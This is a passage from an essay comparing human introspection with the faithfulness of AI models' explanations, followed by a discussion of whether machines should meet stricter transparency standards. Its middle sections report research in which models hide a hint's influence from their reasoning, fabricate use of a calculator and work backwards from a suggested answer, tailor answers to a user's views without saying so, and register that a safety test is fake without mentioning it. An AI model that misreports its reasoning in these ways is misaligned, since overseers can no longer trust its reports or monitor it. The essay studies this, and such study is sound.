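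Some people described their choices almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves did not predict who would be accurate.

Carlson and colleagues used a similar approach to study motives in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two were strongly correlated, and participants again did better than observers. In two of the experiments, the researchers changed participants' preferences about how to treat others, and participants' reports changed to match. This counts against the idea that people just repeat a fixed theory about themselves, though participants might have noticed that they were choosing differently.

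The one consistent distortion was that people whose motives did not match their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. They may have known their motives and been reluctant to admit them, or they may have deceived themselves.

### Why some false reports do not discredit the rest

The stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study were identical, so the shoppers could not have named a real difference between them. The man who praised the earrings could not have given a true account of why he chose that photograph, because he hadn't chosen it. Experiments like these show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. Similarly, people tested only with visual illusions would misjudge the length of nearly every line, but this wouldn't show that they can't judge length.

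Observers who saw the same choices and could make the same guesses were right less often than the people who made the choices. This makes it harder for a sceptic to maintain that the same process may produce both true and false reports, with the true ones being only lucky guesses. The sceptic's objection is still a good one against anyone who relies on the optician's example alone.

The most accurate reports came from people who had weighed a few visible features and had no reason to be embarrassed about them. Bortolotti describes a company director in nearly the opposite position. She hires Tim rather than Arya and explains that he was more confident and had more relevant experience, although the two candidates were equal in both respects. If Tim's sex influenced her, it was not on any list of criteria. She would be ashamed to discover its influence, and because the candidates were so close,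 she had little else to remember about why she preferred him. Asking her why she chose him also encourages her to defend her decision. She would be more likely to answer accurately if she could say that she wasn't sure, and if she had written down how much each criterion mattered before she met the candidates.

The nurse falls between the director and the people who chose homes. If she names a sign such as mottled skin, she may well be right, because such signs are visible and plausible and she has no motive to hide what alarmed her about the infant. But nobody gave her a list of attributes, and she probably took in several signs at once. She is less likely to realise that she was more worried because he was the last infant on her round, or because the one before him was so healthy.

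A researcher could find out how far to trust the nurse's account of her reasons by extending the experiment with altered films. After judging the films, the nurse would say how much each sign had influenced her, and the researcher would compare her answers with the effects of the alterations. Other nurses would watch the same films, see her judgements and try to guess what had influenced her. If her answers were no more accurate than their guesses, the doctor could learn as much about her reasons by asking one of her colleagues. If her answers were much more accurate, he would have grounds to take her account seriously, at least for the signs whose influence she had described accurately in the experiment.

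## How well AI systems' stated reasons match the causes of their outputs

Researchers can test a language model's explanations more directly than the nurse's, because they can give the model the same question twice with one thing changed, and the first run will not affect the second. Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought and hope to learn from it why a model answered as it did.

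### Adding a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model correctly answers B. The researcher asks again, but mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes one way to score the test. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and every hint suggests a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of switches to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switched to the hinted answer on 40 of 200 questions and acknowledged the hint's influence in 10 of those cases, its score would be 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. The questions are open-ended because, on a multiple-choice question with three wrong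 options, a model that picked a wrong option at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that models' answers changed in response to features their chains of thought did not mention, such as a supposed expert's suggestion. In 2025 Anthropic's "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested two models trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training made models use hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

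These omissions are harder to excuse than the stocking shoppers' mistakes. Like each shopper, a model sees only one version of the choice, but the professor's opinion is in plain view and is an obvious possible influence. The hint may sometimes have worked by leading the model to an argument for C, which the model then reported. Even so, a reader would not learn that the model would have answered B without the hint.

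Hint tests also don't show whether the written steps led to the answer. Lanham and colleagues investigated this in Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the model's answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Young reports that the models' reliance on their written steps varied considerably from task to task.

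### Results from 2026

Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Acknowledgement rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and hints that invited the model to agree with somebody (53.9 per cent). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in a question's metadata or about how the answer would be graded.

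Comparing these figures with those from 2025 is risky because the rate depends on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, two of the methods gave the same classification hardly more often than expected by chance. The differences between models within Young's study are more informative because the same methods were used for every model.

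The final answer, which the user sees, may reveal much less than the chain of thought. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the two texts diverged in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The divergence rate was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. Young thinks that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. But final answers also omit many things because they are much shorter, and a keyword search may count a chain of thought that mentions the professor only to dismiss him.

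Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard. They asked 15 open-weight models about questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's outlook. A chain of thought passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to that outlook. They then calculated how often a model followed the user's preference without saying so:

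unstated rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of a model's answers followed the preference and 30 per cent of those stated the decision, then 35 per cent of all its answers (0.5 × 0.7) would follow the preference without stating the decision.

The information was sometimes a plain summary and sometimes material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's outlook. It could appear in the user's message or in the results of a tool, such as a program that retrieves files. Every model stated its decision less often when it had to infer the user's outlook, and also when the information came from a tool. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This matters on a ward, where a language model would get much of its information from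 records it looked up rather than from the doctor's question.

Gema and colleagues included only cases in which the model had not taken a side when it knew nothing about the user. But an answer to a two-sided question can match the user's view by chance, so some of the cases counted as unstated influence may involve no influence. Gema and colleagues also note that they measured what models wrote and did not test whether the chain of thought caused the answer.

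Those were all open-weight models. For closed models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A hint test shows that an explanation has left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out by tracing the activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

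The researchers first built a replacement for part of the network, using 30 million "features" that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "this number ends in 9". The replacement imitates the network's inner steps as well as its outputs, whereas LIME's surrogates imitate only the outputs. The researchers used it to map which features affected which others, then checked the map by changing features in the original network.

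When the model added 36 and 59, it used two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92 by treating the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. The other used something like a memorised table to find that last digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. In this simplified picture, the estimate can be off by almost 5 and the answer will still be correct, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart.

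The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is sound and would justify the answer to anyone who doubted it. The reply is also partly right about what the model did, since the model did combine a 6 and a 9. But it leaves out the estimate, and carrying the 1 does not match what the researchers found.

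Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people describe the method they learned at school. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method the model uses. A child who had taught herself to add by rounding might similarly recite the textbook method when a teacher asked how she got her answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that adults explain their choices in much the same way.

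The evidence for the last-digit process is fairly strong, because the researchers found it operating when nobody had asked for a sum. In one text, the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the model's answer changed to 1998.

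However, the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published were the successes. The addition study shows that a fluent explanation of a correct method can misdescribe what a model did, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The model also gave its answer before anyone asked for an explanation, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. If the model had written the steps first, each step would have been part of its input for the next, and carrying the 1 might have led to 95.

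Written steps don't always have this role, even when they come first. Lindsey and colleagues traced one chain of thought in which the model needed the square root of 0.64 and did calculate it. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. They then told it that somebody had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When they suggested other answers, the working changed to fit. Hint tests are designed to detect this kind of influence, which the researchers observed here in the model's internal processing.

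### Models that report their own preferences

Language models can sometimes describe their decisions much better than this. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess, then asked the models to report them. Their method resembles the one Morris and colleagues used with people choosing homes.

The researchers invented 100 decisions, each for a different character. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each decision differed in five attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They calculated which option each character would choose and trained the models on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the training data.

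The researchers next had the models make new choices and estimated the weights that best fitted those choices. The fitted weights correlated closely with the intended ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider similar choices but to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| Correlation between reported weights and those that fitted the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
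|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To give the models practice, the researchers trained them on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 means they account for about 55 per cent. The trained models came close to the correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people in one of their studies, although those people had no practice.

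This is evidence that the models had some access to what drove their choices, because the experiment rules out two easier ways of getting the answers right. They could not have used common sense, since the weights were random and the original models' guesses were almost useless. They also could not have inferred the weights from their choices, as an observer might, because those choices were in other conversations.

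The practice also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not chosen, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. This result is harder to interpret, because common sense may have shaped both the choices and the reports. A model that assumes Valjean is poor could choose the cheaper cereal and report that price matters to him, without any access to how it chose. That might explain why the reports were fairly accurate before practice. It doesn't easily explain why they improved, though the models may have learned to use the scale better. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how accurate guesses based on common sense alone can be.

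Plunkett and colleagues also mention the possibility that training a model to make the choices Macbeth would make also taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly, without the description depending on how the model chooses. The model would then be like a man who has learned both to drive on the left and to say "I drive on the left", and who would keep saying it if he started driving on the right.

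### Whether the report and the decision have the same source

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated this possibility by repeating the experiment on open-weight models, whose workings they could examine. They distinguish reports that are only accurate from those that are also grounded, meaning that they arise from the process they describe.

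Learning to choose did not automatically make the models' reports accurate. Partway through training, the choices of the 32-billion-weight version of the model Qwen3 correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting.

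To see what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training from one layer after another. In the later version of the model, the preferences seemed to be stored five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a preference has to appear early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. They tested this on a smaller version that could not report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

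They also created 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, only one of which reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the others to recover the same share of the effect.

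This makes it less likely that accurate reporting is a separate behaviour learned in training. But the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot establish how an individual model produces its reports. A model with an accurate report and a low similarity score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly through an unrelated process. The experiment also tested only simple preferences with five weights.

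### Whether an outsider could do as well

In the human studies, people described their own choices better than observers did. Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the results are mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model did better, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

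A model's accurate report about itself is not good evidence of self-knowledge if another model could make the same report equally well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. A different model could do this just as well from the same text, presumably because very random writing looks odd to any reader.

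Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even an advantage over outsiders is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. Dependence on internal states is not enough either, because every answer a model gives depends on them, including its answer to whether a film review is favourable. They require a model to represent its states as its own. In earlier work, Claude models had sometimes detected when researchers inserted a concept directly into their activations. Singh and colleagues tried this on four open-weight models and added trials in which ordinary text drew attention to the concept instead. The models often reported tampering in those trials too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

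A doctor who asks a model for its reasons needs a report that is accurate because it depends on whatever produced the answer, which doesn't require introspection in this strong sense. Another of Singh and colleagues' points matters more to him. They suggest that the models in *Self-Interpretability* may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. The doctor could learn from such knowledge how a model usually weighs a fast heart rate, but not that a remark in the infant's notes had changed its answer this time.

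Stored knowledge could also explain why the same kind of system does well in one test and badly in another. Plunkett and colleagues asked models about five listed attributes that the models had used many times. In tests that use hints, the model has to mention a single influence without being asked about it. A doctor would probably learn more by asking the model whether a particular remark had affected its answer than by waiting for the model to mention it, but would still have to check the reply.

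### What a model is in a position to report

When a model explains its output, it might leave out a cause because it cannot put that part of its processing into words, or because it could but doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a way to tell these two cases apart. They searched Anthropic's models for activation patterns that make a model more likely to use a certain word, immediately or later in the text.

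Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with the activations h at one layer. The researchers measured how small changes in these activations alter the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. The lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the part of the model that turns the final layer into scores for words, and "norm" adjusts the scale. The averaging matters because it picks out patterns that generally prepare a model to output a word, rather than ones that happen to lead to it in a single sentence.

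When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. Partway through, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. The lens also picked up a model's recognition of a bug in some code and of a face in a picture. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of the patterns the lens detects are strongly active at once, and that most of a model's processing happens outside them. When they suppressed the patterns, a model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complicated reasoning.

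They compare this with the small part of the brain's activity that people can describe, but take no position on whether models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), questioned the team during the research, and the findings developed partly in response to their questions.

If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a model may be unable to describe some of its methods even when it tries to be honest. The two processes that added 36 and 59 could be an example, since they seem to be routine calculations that happen outside the reportable patterns. The lens also revealed concepts that a model could have reported but did not. During a safety test, for instance, a model sometimes had "fake" or "fictional" among its active words but did not write that it suspected a test.

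The lens could therefore help researchers interpret a model's failure to mention a hint. If "professor" scored highly while the model switched its answer to C, the model was probably in a position to mention him, like the people whose pupils widened at a switched photograph that they did not remark on. Researchers would still have to suppress the pattern and see whether the answer went back to B. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the hint might have affected the answer in a form that the model could not report or that the lens could not detect. The lens works only for concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single unit of text, unless researchers extend it, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

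## Whether machines should have to explain more than people do

Neither people nor language models can always say what led to their judgements, so it may seem unfair to demand an explanation from the network on the ward while accepting "he looks wrong to me" from the nurse. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) made an influential complaint of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, arguing that regulators expect too much of machines because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves.

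### The argument from human opacity

In a reply from 2024, Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

- Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
- If so, they are transparent enough, because we accept that level of transparency from people.
- It is therefore a mistake to ask them to be more transparent.

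The conclusion is blunter than Zerilli and colleagues' position. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. They object mainly to demands to see how a system works internally when nobody expects the same of a person.

Much of their evidence concerns people with authority over others. They quote a researcher who says a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". A review of research on prejudicial publicity found that it affects judges and jurors similarly, though both try hard to be impartial. Judges write down their reasons, but a judge who has already decided what would be fair may search the precedents for something to support it. Higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. When sentencing, a judge may state how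 much weight she gave each factor without knowing how she arrived at those weights.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that bias does not justify a stricter standard for machines either. A prejudiced person may keep her view despite evidence against it. But if a face-recognition system wrongly treats Asian people's eyes as closed in passport photographs, engineers can train it on more varied faces. Zerilli and colleagues class this as a bias in the system's inputs, not in the system itself. That seems wrong by their own definition, which counts a bias as part of the system if inputs have permanently changed its structure, as training changes a network's weights. Engineers also have to discover a bias before they can correct it, which is easy when a traveller complains about a rejected photograph but harder when a network gives someone a slightly lower score.

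As in Zerilli's own paper, they want short explanations in ordinary terms rather than descriptions of a system's inner workings. They recommend four styles of explanation that the computer scientist Reuben Binns and colleagues identified, with car insurance as the example.

| Style | What a driver might learn |
|---|---|
| Influence of each factor | Her trips at night raised her predicted risk of an accident, and her experience lowered it |
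| Figures for similar people | 26 per cent of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest price |
| A similar case | Claire, aged 38, drove 850 miles a month, a quarter of her trips were at night, and she had an accident within a year |
| A change that would alter the result | She would have qualified for the cheapest price if 10 per cent or less of her driving had been at night |

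A driver could use the list of influences or the suggested change to question the decision. Claire's case is less helpful because it doesn't show whether her age, mileage or night trips made the difference.

Zerilli and colleagues would also set the standard by what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Parole decisions call for regular checks on performance, while a certificate may be enough for a program that ranks web pages. They point out that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, in reply to the argument that machines need stricter rules because one program can affect millions of people. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and fairer than people. They saw no similar case for demanding better explanations from machines, because they knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more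 transparent than people.

### Why people seem easier to understand

The double standard may partly come from an illusion. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reported experiments on how well people think they understand human and automated decisions. Each of the first three had about 400 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. The experiments concerned predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend, assessing job applicants from videos, and diagnosing arthritis from scans. Half the participants read that a person made the judgement, and half that an algorithm did. They rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7, either immediately or after trying to explain it in detail.

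| Average rating | Person, rated immediately | Algorithm, rated immediately | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job applicants | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who had to explain first rated their understanding of the judge 2.13 points lower than those who rated it immediately. For the algorithm that did the judge's job, the difference was only 0.93. The results for recruiters and radiologists were similar. The effect was statistically reliable in all three experiments but small, accounting for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

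Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would do the same. They tested this with another 400 participants, telling some that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend and the rest that people find it very difficult. This time everyone rated their understanding of the process before and after trying to explain it. Among those told it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, they fell by 0.48 for a judge and 0.91 for an algorithm, but the difference between those two falls could have been chance. In a similar experiment on diagnosis, ratings for a radiologist fell by 1.06 points, but only by 0.36 among participants who had first described how they differed from a radiologist.

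This may be why the nurse's remark seems more informative than a score of 0.93, since the doctor can imagine looking at the infant himself. But the experiments measured how well people thought they understood a decision, so they don't show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque. Participants also had no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked, which people outside the experiments sometimes have. An illusion may explain why people hold machines to a stricter standard, but that wouldn't show that the standard is wrong.

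### Faults in the design

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, *AI & Society*, 2021) describes two kinds of situation that call for more explanation from machines than from people. One is a fault in the machine's design. The Boeing 737 Max had an automatic stabilising system that relied heavily on one sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, that sensor gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle, so the system pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That describes what the system did but leaves out the design mistake of letting one faulty sensor have such an effect.

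Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore deny that the kind of explanation we accept from people is always enough for a machine. They grant that human behaviour sometimes needs a deeper explanation too. When someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities without wanting to insult anyone, a doctor would cite the disorder, not the person's beliefs. But nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can often examine a machine's design and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, so we should normally expect more transparency from machines if more is feasible for them. They add that people are more responsible for the machines they design than for other people's decisions.

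The crash is good evidence that investigators need to know about a machine's design. It is weaker evidence about opaque networks, because the stability system was ordinary software that engineers could read. The crash also suggests that Zerilli and colleagues were wrong to contrast short explanations with descriptions of a machine's insides, because "it relied on one sensor" describes the design in terms any passenger could understand.

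Engineers could test how often such knowledge matters by planting faults in copies of a network. One team would look for the faults using only short explanations of the network's outputs, and another could also examine its design and activations. Günther and Kasirzadeh's case would be stronger if the second team found many more faults.

The other situation is a network whose workings nobody can describe in terms of beliefs, even when nothing has gone wrong. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine one that decides whether a picture shows a dog from 1,200 numbers, each of which gives the colour of a pixel. One quantity that affects its answer is:

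x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Here x₁ is the number for the first pixel, and so on. Nobody knows what this quantity stands for. Perhaps the network would have reported a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture that pixel might make no difference. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that Dennett's intentional stance does not apply to such a network. Their conclusion contradicts the premise that machines are as transparent as people, since people can at least offer reasons that others understand.

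Günther and Kasirzadeh's conclusion is too strong, because Dennett did not require every step inside a system to correspond to a belief. Anyone who assumes that an accurate network "thinks" there is a dog whenever there is one will predict most of its answers. This does not explain why it thinks so, but the nurse cannot always give such an explanation either. Demanding greater transparency might also achieve little, since a description of the design would contain many more quantities like this one. It may be better not to use such a network where the reasons for a decision matter. How many networks are like this depends on whether researchers keep finding patterns they can interpret and test, as they did for the squares on an Othello board.

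### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill doesn't dispute that machines are as transparent as people, but he argues that this isn't enough, because what is hidden in a machine may be more dangerous. The processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems, by contrast, learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly.

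Hill's most dramatic example is the fear that an advanced AI system might turn the universe into paper clips because it found a strange way to follow its instructions. No person would decide to do that, however badly they explained their decisions. His more ordinary example is discrimination. If machines discriminated only in the ways people do, he thinks "people are biased too" would be a powerful reply. But machines may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for, and plausible reasons could help hide the discrimination.

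Hill does not regard his view as a double standard. He would also not trust some people with our decisions if their minds varied and changed as much as AI systems do and might be as indifferent to human concerns.

Hill offers no measurements, but a hospital could collect some. It could give the records of 500 infants to 20 nurses and to 20 networks from different makers, then repeat the test a year later, after the makers had updated their networks. If the nurses mostly missed the same infants both times, while the infants missed by the networks varied from one network to another and from one version to the next, Hill would have good evidence.

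A single network may be more stable than he suggests. The network on the ward gives the same score for the same readings until engineers update it, whereas the clinicians in Goldberg's study were less consistent.

Uniform mistakes also have a disadvantage. Suppose two nurses each miss 10 out of every 100 septic infants. If they miss the same ten, the second nurse catches none of the infants the first one missed. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only about one in 100. A network that makes unfamiliar mistakes could therefore be a useful check on the nurse, even if it would be risky to let it replace her.

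### Reasons that people live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, denies that machines are as transparent as people. He notes that Zerilli and colleagues infer from the claim that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives that human decisions are never more transparent than those of machines. His main argument is that giving a reason affects what people do afterwards. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she then treats inexperience as unimportant, so she tends to act on that reason in future, even if it was not what moved her originally. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

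Some of his evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People who had explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected later chose it when they saw the same pair again. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false answer, and their opinions could stay changed for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for that answer. An explanation may therefore predict a person's later choices even when it is wrong about the original one.

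Peters contrasts this with a separate program, such as LIME, that explains a network's decisions. Suppose a network predicts reoffending from prisoners' ethnicity, but the program reports that the network uses their age, because the two are correlated. The report does not affect the network, so the explanation for the next prisoner will be just as wrong unless someone intervenes. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation might start to consider age. Peters thinks developers had little reason to make a network follow its explanations, because this would probably make the network less accurate.

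Peters also argues that an opaque human judgement can have a transparent origin. A nurse might learn a sign of infection in a lecture, check for it deliberately until checking becomes a habit, and later forget why it matters. A network that finds correlations in records has no such history, although Peters accepts that people can absorb prejudices in the same way as the network does correlations.

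The regulative effect does distinguish people from programs like LIME, but it comes too late to help the first prisoner. If the officer kept him in jail because of his ethnicity, her later consistency does not make her explanation to him true, and may even help hide what she did. She might also start considering age while still considering ethnicity. Peters admits that people sometimes fail to live up to their reasons, but he thinks they usually succeed, partly because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. The rarity of such accusations is weak evidence, since applicants and prisoners seldom learn how the same person treated anybody else.

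The altered films would provide a better test. Half the nurses would explain their judgements and half would not. If Peters is right, nurses who said that mottled skin had worried them should depend on it more a month later than similar nurses who gave no reasons. This would make them easier to predict, though not necessarily better at recognising sepsis.

### Language models that state reasons

Peters compared people with systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model can do both. Within a conversation, a reason it has written becomes part of its input and can influence its next answer. But if the model assesses another infant in a new conversation, what it wrote about the first normally has no effect.

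Training could supply the missing connection. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its descriptions of its behaviour in one context match how it behaves in another. For example, a model that describes itself as refusing requests involving discrimination should refuse a specific request of that kind. Training can produce this match by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it, and the second would come close to the self-regulation that Peters thought machines lacked.

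*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's descriptions of its behaviour can also change as that behaviour changes. Researchers trained models on explanations of how an earlier version had behaved, while discouraging large changes in the behaviour itself. The models' explanations still matched their own current behaviour better than the earlier version's. When further training changed the models' behaviour, their explanations changed too. This counts against the worry that a model might keep describing preferences it no longer has.

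An explanation that tracks a model's behaviour may be accurate, but it does not commit the model to using the same criterion in future. If the criterion changed, the explanation might correctly reflect the change, but nothing would hold the model to the old one. A parole officer who abandons last week's reason has to justify the change, which matters to prisoners who expect consistent treatment.

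The form of a model's description also affects how easily people can check it. *Position* (2026) distinguishes general descriptions, such as "I am honest", from counterfactual ones that compare two cases. A doctor could describe an infant with and without a steady temperature, in separate conversations, to test a model's claim that it would be less worried if the temperature were steady.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument about networks without recognisable beliefs is weak when applied to language models, since people can often predict a model's answers by treating it as a well-informed speaker. Their argument about design faults still applies, because a model may be unable to report a fault in its own design. Hill's argument may be stronger for language models, because developers replace them often and a new version can make new kinds of mistakes while giving equally fluent reasons.

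### What to ask of the nurse and the network

When an alarm sounds, the doctor needs much the same information from the nurse and the network. He has to decide quickly whether to order a blood test, and he would benefit from knowing what sign to look for or how often such alarms have been right. The network's weights would be no more use to him than a scan of the nurse's brain, so Zerilli and colleagues are right about this situation. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this matters more than transparency about how it works. The network could do this by pointing out the infant's swinging temperature, which the doctor could then check. But this would not warn him that the network relies on a single temperature probe.

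The hospital should therefore ask for more before it installs the network. Engineers can run it on altered records to see what it does when a probe comes loose. The nurse is harder to test and, as Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing, has a right to privacy, which a machine does not have. The hospital has worked with many nurses and knows roughly what mistakes to expect from them. If the network's maker installs a new version overnight, the hospital may have to repeat many of its tests.

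Unlike the network, the nurse can also be questioned about her explanation after an alarm. If she says that mottled skin worried her, her colleagues can ask a month later why she ignored it in another infant. The hospital has to take the matter up with the network's maker if the display lists temperature as the main factor and later scores do not fit that explanation.

Requiring too much explanation from machines could lead to deaths if it kept hospitals from using a better network. A House of Lords committee said in 2018 that regulators must be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as medicine, even if it might be less accurate. Suppose an opaque network detected 95 of every 100 septic infants in a trial, a simpler one that engineers fully understood detected 90, and both raised equally few false alarms. Choosing the simpler network would seem to mean missing five more septic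 infants in every 100.

But suppose also that every probe in the trial was firmly attached, and that the opaque network detects only half as many infections when a probe is loose. If probes are loose a tenth of the time, it will detect:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 47.5 = 90.25 of every 100

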